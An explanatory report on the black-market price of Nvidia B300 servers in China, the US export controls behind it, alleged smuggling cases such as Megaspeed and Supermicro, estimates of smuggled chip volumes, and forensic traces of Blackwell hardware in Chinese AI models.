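# The chip smuggling crackdown and the price of Nvidia servers in China

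## What was reported about Nvidia server prices in April 2026?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that firms use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a government licence before they send the most powerful of these chips to China, and its policy is to refuse licences for the newest ones. Chinese firms still want the chips, and they buy hardware exported in breach of the US rules on a black market inside China, which many reports call the grey market. This market has no official price list, so outsiders learn its prices mostly from traders and buyers who talk to journalists.

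In a Reuters exclusive published on 30 April 2026, *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported that a B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, cost about 7 million yuan (roughly $1 million) in China, up from about 4 million yuan in late 2025. The figures came from four people in the industry, who spoke on condition of anonymity. Two of them also said the server cost about $550,000 in the United States, up from around $500,000 in late 2025.

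### The report and its sources

The four sources said prices began rising early in 2026 and rose steeply once smuggling came under pressure. They said the scarcity began with the US prosecution in March of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Pan and colleagues add another cause, uncertainty over exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to license for China. Some firms that could no longer afford to buy servers were considering renting them, at up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. Many avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions.

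Nvidia did not dispute the price. It said that restrictions bar the B300 from sale in China and that its partners must commit to strict compliance. It also said that as systems grow larger and more complex, "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" (diversion means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared). Nvidia said it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective".

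The Reuters report relies on four anonymous people. It does not say whether they buy, sell or broker servers, or whether 7 million yuan was an asking price or a sum that somebody had paid. A seller would have an interest in a high figure appearing in the press. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reprinted the Reuters text, and The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) retold it the same day, so both rely on the same four people.

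Two later accounts roughly fit these figures. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the same starting price of around 4 million yuan, but it cites the Reuters report and so may not be independent. Better evidence comes from a broker who spoke to the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, in an article carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻's *倒卖B300*, roughly "Reselling the B300"). He said he had moved one B300 server from Japan to China in March 2026 and another in April, for a small fee, and learned only afterwards that the pair were worth more than 10 million yuan at Shenzhen prices of the time, or more than 5 million each. This confirms a large rise since late 2025, but it is as compatible with a price of 5.5 million yuan as with 7 million.

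The news site Semafor reported in a short item the same day that prices for some Nvidia servers in China had "doubled to nearly $1 million". Reuters had written that demand "nearly doubled" prices to about 7 million yuan, so Semafor's version moved "nearly" from the increase to the price. Both parts of Semafor's phrase are slightly off by Reuters' numbers. The rise from 4 million to 7 million yuan is 75%, and 7 million yuan is about $1.02 million at the exchange rate Reuters printed, 6.8302 yuan to the dollar.

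The Next Web's headline also uses "nearly double", but to compare the price in China with the US price. That ratio is 1.86, while the ratio for the rise over time is 1.75. The two numbers are close by coincidence.

### The China premium

The China premium is the difference between a server's black-market price in China and its price in the United States. The table shows the calculation, using figures from the Reuters report.

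| | Late 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price in China, yuan | 4 million | 7 million |
| Price in China, dollars at 6.83 yuan | $586,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Price in the United States | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| China premium, dollars | $86,000 | $475,000 |
| China premium, share of US price | 17% | 86% |

The late-2025 column uses April's exchange rate, which overstates the earlier price in dollars if the yuan was weaker in late 2025. At 7.0 yuan to the dollar, 4 million yuan is $571,000 and the premium is 14%. At 7.1, the premium is 13%. Either rate makes the later jump slightly larger.

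Rounding matters much more, because all the prices are given as "about" or "around" a round number. If the true late-2025 price was 3.5 million yuan, the premium then was 2%; if it was 4.5 million, the premium was 32%. An error of half a million yuan either way in the April price has a smaller relative effect, putting that premium between 73% and roughly 100%. The data therefore support the claim that the premium went from small to very large, but not a precise estimate of how small it had been.

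Reuters does not say whether its figures include tax. China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong, according to *Caijing*, and a B300 contract from September 2026 that the magazine saw quotes a price with tax included. If the Reuters figures also include tax, a $500,000 server would have cost $565,000 with only the tax added, which is nearly the full late-2025 price. A Chinese buyer at the end of 2025 would then have paid hardly more for a banned server than a lawful importer would have paid for a permitted one. The April price would still be about 65% above the US price with tax.

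Even after all of these adjustments, the China premium widened. The US price rose by only 10% over the same months. If the Chinese price had risen by the same percentage, it would have reached 4.4 million yuan. The remaining 2.6 million yuan of the increase was specific to China, so higher server prices worldwide can explain only a small part of the rise. The main cause must be in China or on the routes into it.

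### What a B300 server is

Nvidia sells its own version of the machine, the DGX B300, and partners such as Supermicro build others around the same eight GPUs. According to Nvidia's manual, the DGX B300 is a steel box 44 cm high, 48 cm wide and 90 cm deep that draws 14.5 kilowatts. The version with built-in power supplies weighs 168 kg, or a little over 200 kg when packed for transport. The box also holds two Intel processors, storage drives and network cards fast enough to join many servers into one cluster. Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025, according to Pan and colleagues, so the late-2025 price dates from its first months on the market.

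Its appeal comes mostly from two specifications, the first of which is speed. Reuters gives 14 petaFLOPS per GPU at FP4 precision. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, and FP4 stores each number in four bits, which is coarse but often good enough for running a trained model. NVIDIA's product page lists 108 petaFLOPS for the whole server, or 13.5 per GPU, which Reuters evidently rounded. The page also lists 144 petaFLOPS for when the chip can skip some of the multiplications by zero.

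Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor. A language model consists of billions of parameters, the values it learned in training, and the GPU must read the ones it needs from memory to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). A parameter stored in four bits takes half a byte, so a model with 300 billion parameters takes up about 150 gigabytes. NVIDIA's technical blog says that models of more than 300 billion parameters can fit entirely in one GPU's memory. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes at the same precision, so two GPUs can hold its parameters. Spreading a model over more chips adds time because the chips have to exchange intermediate results at every step.

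This matters most for inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Firms that sell access to a model charge by the token, so their margin depends on the cost of producing each one. Nvidia cites benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which chips of the B300's generation produce tokens at up to 35 times lower cost than chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia chose this figure as its best case, and it applies to one kind of workload. But even with a modest part of that gain, a buyer can pay well above the US price and still produce tokens more cheaply than on older machines. This helps explain why a buyer would pay $128,000 per GPU when an American firm pays about $69,000.

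### US export controls on AI chips

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, US policy before 2018 let firms across the semiconductor industry sell China a wide range of products and services. The US has since tightened the controls, and in October 2022 it began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in China.

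The official reasons for the export controls are mainly military. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state seeks to apply commercial advances in semiconductors and AI to military purposes. Its later report, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), cites the value AI chips may have for "malicious actors" and for the military capabilities of US adversaries. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, gives a broader motive, which is that governments want a lead in the most powerful chips for geopolitical and technological advantage. Such a policy is hard to apply to AI servers because the same machine can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory, and nothing in the hardware shows which.

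The rules have changed several times since 2022, and not always in the same direction. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a second rule, which took effect in November 2023, kept the China-wide requirement, changed the technical threshold for which chips it covered, and had exporters notify the government of some chips just below that threshold. The rule also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes as clarifying an existing duty.

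Nvidia responded to the early rules by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market. One of these, the H20, did not need a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it now did. The Next Web reported that the company took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase commitments. A month later, BIS loosened a different part of the policy. It announced that it would withdraw and not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, which would have tightened controls on advanced chips from 15 May.

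President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law on 15 January. Until then, applications to send such chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, meaning the agency would refuse them unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. Officials would now judge each application for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips on its merits, subject to conditions that Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls strict.

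The B300 is more powerful than the H200, so the relaxation did not cover it. In news reports, calling the B300 "banned" means that a company could in principle apply for a licence to export it but should expect a refusal.

### The legal standing of the trade in China

Shipping a B300 server to China without a licence breaks US rules, as does lying about its destination to get it out of the country. But TechPowerUp, reporting in 2024 on a Reuters review of Chinese purchases, noted that buying and selling the restricted GPUs is not illegal in China. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* likewise distinguishes the recipients, who act lawfully in China, from the people who sell and send them the chips. This explains why the market is so open. The *Financial Times* found sellers who advertised server racks on social media and offered to test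 them for the customer, and a distributor compared the number of vendors to a seafood market.

Some of the trade goes through normal Chinese customs. An employee of a chip services company told *Caijing* that servers obtained through Nvidia's agents are shipped through a third country and Hong Kong, and that the importer must then declare what they are and where they came from.

*Caijing* warns, however, that people who broker, finance or transport restricted servers smuggled into China may be liable as accomplices to smuggling, and that a court may not protect a contract for goods of unlawful origin. Other governments also prosecute the export. In August 2026, AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that nine people had been charged there, including one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro.

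Chinese companies also have reason to worry about US enforcement. In May 2025 BIS warned that merely using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating US export controls, and that penalties could include prison and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning did not concern smuggled Nvidia servers, but a large firm with business abroad could reasonably conclude from it that keeping such servers in China would not fully protect it from US penalties. This is consistent with the reluctance to keep Nvidia hardware on the books that Reuters' sources described.

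Beijing may not keep allowing Nvidia imports either. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese customs had added a gaming card, which Nvidia had adapted to comply with US rules, to its list of banned goods. The ban came as the government pressed technology companies to use domestic chips.

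## How did banned Nvidia servers reach China, and how many?

Chinese law does not forbid buying and selling smuggled GPUs, so smugglers mainly need to hide the destination from the manufacturer and from officials outside China. They usually do this through a buyer in a third country. In most documented cases, a server maker sells machines to a company in a place such as Singapore or Malaysia, where most such sales needed no US licence until November 2026. That company or its brokers ship the machines on to China, where a distributor sells them to a data centre operator.

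### The supply chain

In the first sale, the server maker receives its normal price and may not know where the machine will end up. In mid-2025 the *Financial Times* saw pictures of goods for sale in China with the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus, but found no sign that these companies knew about the sales (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). The maker's legal risk is greater if its own staff take part, as US prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro.

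The intermediary in the third country presents itself, or a customer it names, as the final user. It profits from the difference between the normal price and what a Chinese buyer will pay. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, includes two deals for which reporters had both figures. One broker's hardware, worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $103 million, a markup of 106%. Another's, worth $180 million, sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Everyone along the route has to be paid out of these markups.

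The intermediary also carries much of the legal risk. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes companies that lie to suppliers about who will use the servers. Each such offence carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). In one case, the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges of fraud and money laundering in July 2026.

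One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory on-site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. But inspections do not always work. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee in 2025 that some smugglers, warned of a visit, had disguised other servers as the ones they had already sent to China.

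The people who move the servers may earn little. One broker told *Caijing* that he had moved two B300 servers from Japan for a small fee. Some shipments are also small. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of older Nvidia chips to two Chinese companies in export records, worth $642,060 in all. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam, and then to a company in Suzhou.

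Distributors in China range from traders with a few dozen chips to companies that sell hundreds of millions of dollars' worth. One vendor told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A distributor keeps part of the markup but can lose money if the US relaxes its rules before the stock is sold. Epoch AI notes that demand for black-market chips appeared to fall in July 2025, when the US lifted its restrictions on the H20. The data-centre operator that finally buys the server pays for every intermediary's margin, and Nvidia will not support the machine.

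### Megaspeed of Singapore

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is at the center of the largest alleged smuggling case outside the Supermicro prosecution.

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023 after splitting from a Chinese gaming company. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports from business filings that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. A reporter for The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found only two employees at its Singapore office on a weekday in 2025. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, adds that Megaspeed imported equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand and did not explain who had paid for it. A fast-growing cloud company may well buy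 hardware on credit, but it is unusual that nobody outside the company knows who provided it.

#### Purchases through Aivres

Most of the hardware came through Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The *Financial Times* traced the route from company filings and interviews with about a dozen people. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) summarised its findings in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (roughly "How did the Nvidia AI chips the US blocked flow into China?"). In March 2023 the US government put Inspur on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The listing did not cover Aivres, which stayed an Nvidia partner and could keep buying chips.

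Nvidia also ran its own checks, asking large buyers for at least three years of company records and for proof that most of their owners and managers were not Chinese nationals. Megaspeed could show a company history going back to 2015, and its filings list two officers, one of them a director, who are both Singapore citizens, so it may have looked acceptable on paper. However, C4ADS describes a web of ultimate owners who may have Chinese ties, and Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the company to past investment by the Chinese state. Chinese ownership could have made the sales unlawful, since a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it installs the chips, but it would not show that the chips went to China.

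Three accounts put the imports at $4.6 billion but disagree about the period. The *Financial Times* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, declared imports of that value from Aivres in the year from December 2024. Bloomberg gave "at least $4.6 billion" for all of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2023 to November 2025, and C4ADS dates the same sum to 2022–2025. The matching totals suggest that all three used the same trade records. If the *Financial Times* has the dates right, nearly all the imports arrived in that one year. That is hard to reconcile with the $3 billion of assets at the end of 2024, unless much of the $3 billion was prepayments or something other than Nvidia hardware.

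#### What inspectors found

In late 2024, BIS officials visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and saw advanced chips in boxes, not installed in servers. They took this as a sign that the chips might be on their way to China. The chips could also have been in boxes because they arrived before the building or its power supply was ready.

Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in transit or stored elsewhere, or may have arrived after Nvidia's count. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that anywhere from none to all 50,000 reached China.

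BIS made another check on 24 June 2025, this time with Alice Huang present. Megaspeed has cited such visits in its defence. It said in a December 2025 statement that six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it repeated its denial and said it had hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports, according to Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026).

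Nvidia has said that the claims of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", but it stopped selling to Megaspeed. *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to the US Commerce and Justice departments, Nvidia made that decision in June 2025, a month after investigators had asked for its sales records. The decision makes "debunked" sound too strong, although a cautious company may drop a customer without believing the accusations. The year of Aivres imports that the *Financial Times* describes runs several months past June 2025, but an annual total does not show whether shipments continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

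#### Allegation and established fact

Trade records and company filings provide evidence of Megaspeed's sudden growth and its imports from Aivres. The shipment of the chips onward to China remains an allegation. Unnamed sources told the *Financial Times* that a large share of the chips went there, and the newspaper identified a subsidiary of the Chinese games company Century Huatong as a major distributor. It also reported that a senior figure in the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under US sanctions, had helped get the chips into China. The group denies involvement.

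Singapore's police have had trouble establishing the same point. In February 2025 they began investigating whether servers that Megaspeed and several other companies had sent through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the companies' declarations. Fortune (2025) quotes the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, as saying of the final destination, "we do not know for certain at this point". In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained in November 2026 that the US authorities and Supermicro had given the police only limited help. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the investigation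 of Megaspeed and six people was still open on 24 November. Malaysia is separately checking whether Megaspeed's local unit shipped chips elsewhere.

The US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). The rule also names six other companies, including Speedmatrix, and cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. The listing therefore confirms that US officials distrust the company, but it adds no evidence about the missing 50,000 GPUs.

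### Estimates of the quantity

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every total depends on assumptions about how much smuggling went undetected. Some estimates are in dollars, some are in chips, and others are in H100-equivalents, which account for the fact that one new chip can do the work of several old ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, a Hopper-generation Nvidia GPU. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200, the B300's predecessor, counts as about 2.5 H100s.

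The best-known figure comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. According to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025), the newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. One distributor, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Because the figure adds up transactions instead of projecting from a sample, it is the most concrete of the estimates, but it is also a minimum. It covers only one unusual quarter, when Chinese firms had just lost lawful access to the H20.

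The number of chips that a dollar total represents also depends on the black-market price. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or roughly $42,000 each. At the April 2026 B300 price of $128,000 per GPU, the same amount would buy fewer than 8,000. The number of chips could therefore have fallen after the crackdown even if the value of the trade rose.

#### Surveys of the Chinese market

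Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 in a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives their range as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Their median was about 140,000. They mainly multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year.

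As a cross-check, CNAS (2025) looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per single-card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The paper calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers can advertise the same shipment, and sellers can advertise chips they don't have in the hope of finding a supplier later.

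Allen's testimony gives some evidence of a large trade that year. He cites reporters at *The Information*, a technology news site, who interviewed people in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, or at least $800 million in total.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS work to 2025. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

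#### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made two separate estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one from evidence of sales inside China. The two should roughly agree, since smugglers have to obtain every chip and then sell it.

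On the supply side, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged smuggling cases, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of that total, and neither has been resolved. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary but specify only $510 million worth that reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

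Epoch AI then adjusts for undiscovered cases, and this step matters more than any other. It divides the known quantity by the share of smuggling that has been discovered. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, and investigators and reporters have discovered a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total would be under 190,000 if they have discovered 80%, and 1.5 million if they have discovered 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its central value, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find discovery rates of 25% and 33%. The rate for chip smuggling could easily differ from both, and Epoch AI says it cannot confidently choose between 10% and 80% on the available evidence.

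Epoch AI followed the CNAS method for sales inside China. It assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two lowest figures for 2024 gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million, so this part of the estimate is even less certain. Epoch AI ran thousands of random combinations to see which totals came up most often, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer.

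The supply-side estimate has a median of about 530,000, and the sales-side estimate has a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the supply side. The combined median is still closer to the higher figure because both sets contain a few very large totals that raise the averages.

| Estimate | Period | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | At least $1 billion | Contracts, filings, interviews |
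| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | Number of vendors and their sales |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | CNAS figure, projected forward |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Alleged cases and vendor sales |

The estimates by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI overlap widely, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from the CNAS paper. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the error affects all three estimates. None of them counts the B300 separately. Nvidia began shipping that chip in September 2025, so it can make up only a small part of totals that end that December.

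Customs statistics offer a check that does not depend on counting vendors. In a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because exporters in Malaysia have much more reason to hide the destination than importers in China have to hide the origin. But trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. China may record a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also have held no controlled chips.

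#### Nvidia's view

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 3% of the world's stock of AI chips, but about a third of China's AI computing power. Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", which is defensible on a global scale even on this estimate. China's share is more relevant for judging the export controls, because they are meant to limit China's capacity.

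### Evidence of use in China

A few investigators have looked for the chips themselves. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 B300 GPUs, the number in four B300 servers, inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned telecommunications company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava could not pinpoint where the chips physically were. The finding links banned hardware to a Chinese state company, which most of the market evidence does not, but the chips could be outside China because a company's network can extend abroad. The 32 chips are also far too few to test any of the estimates above.

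#### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Further evidence comes from the AI models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six of these models showed traces of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released the six models since April 2026. Their earlier models matched the older Hopper generation.

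The method relies on the random numbers that a developer assigns to a model's parameters before training. A program computes these from a starting number called a seed, so repeating the computation with the same seed and set-up gives the same numbers. A GPU divides the work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each random number ends up in the model. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300, Blackwell chips for larger systems, have 152.

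Training then changes the parameters but leaves some traces of the original values. DePue generated candidate starting values for about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout and looked for those that resembled the finished model. With so many attempts, some will match by luck, and he calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, too high for chance to be a plausible explanation.

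He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had publicly disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. For two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, he reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative explanation he could think of was specially configured hardware from Nvidia's competitor AMD, which also needs a licence for China. He ruled that out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others.

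The result is strong evidence about the machine that produced the starting values but weaker evidence about the machine that did the training. A developer could use a different type of chip for each step, though there is no obvious reason to do so. The method also cannot tell a B200 from a B300. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) stresses that the method does not reveal who owned the chips or whether anybody broke export law.

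It also cannot show where the chips were, which matters most for the smuggling question. A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips in a data centre abroad, and its model will carry the same traces as one trained on smuggled servers in Shenzhen. Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300. Nvidia sells these mainly in rack-sized systems, such as one that joins 72 GPUs, which are harder to smuggle than a single server. For those four models, renting abroad is at least as plausible as smuggling. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, match the B200 or B300. They are more likely than the first four to have been trained on the kind of eight-GPU servers sold on the black market, but they could just as plausibly have been trained in a rented data centre.

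DePue estimates that each training run needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months. He treats Kimi K3.1-Pro as a possible continuation of Kimi K3, which leaves five runs. If all five had run at once, they would have needed roughly 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs. In H100-equivalents, that is about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The models could therefore have been trained even if the smuggled total were far below Epoch AI's lowest estimate.

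DePue estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash took six to eight weeks to train. DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, so the company must have had Blackwell chips by about mid-March, before the crackdown could have had much effect on supply. Other developers seem to have had less access to Blackwell chips, or less need for them. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips.

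## What did the smuggling crackdown consist of?

The crackdown consisted mainly of criminal prosecutions. The US Department of Justice announced a large smuggling case in December 2025 and charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026. Prosecutors in Taiwan brought a related case in August, and the FBI arrested a Californian server dealer in October. BIS, the agency responsible for the export controls, helped with some of these investigations, but it had few agents, and former officials say their superiors obstructed much of their work.

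| Case | Made public | Value given by US prosecutors | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two more arrests |
| Supermicro, New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea; Liaw denies the charges |
| Taiwan | August 2026 | – | Nine people indicted |
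| EarthMade, California | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Owner arrested |

### Operation Gatekeeper

In the first case, Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman from the Houston area, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and that they received $50 million in wire transfers from China.

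According to FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring*, the network obtained the chips by lying about their destination, then relabelled them with the name of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN". Federal officials arrested two more men in late November and early December: Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian executive. The government made the investigation public on 8 December. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* puts the government's seizures at more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

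*DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, describes the case as an escalation. It warns companies that prosecutors are treating deliberate violations as national security crimes that could lead to long prison terms. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) points out that on the day the case was announced, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Hsu had just admitted to smuggling H200s, so Trump's statement may have weakened the warning to smugglers. Reuters' sources said the steep rise in B300 prices came after the March prosecution, which suggests that Gatekeeper alone did not frighten many sellers.

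### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men. The best known was Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Fortune (2026) describes him as a close confidant of the chief executive, Charles Liang. The others were Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

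The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the fullest public account of the allegations. Prosecutors refer to Supermicro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer". They say Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Supermicro, the defendants and Company-1 allegedly forged records showing Company-1 as the final user.

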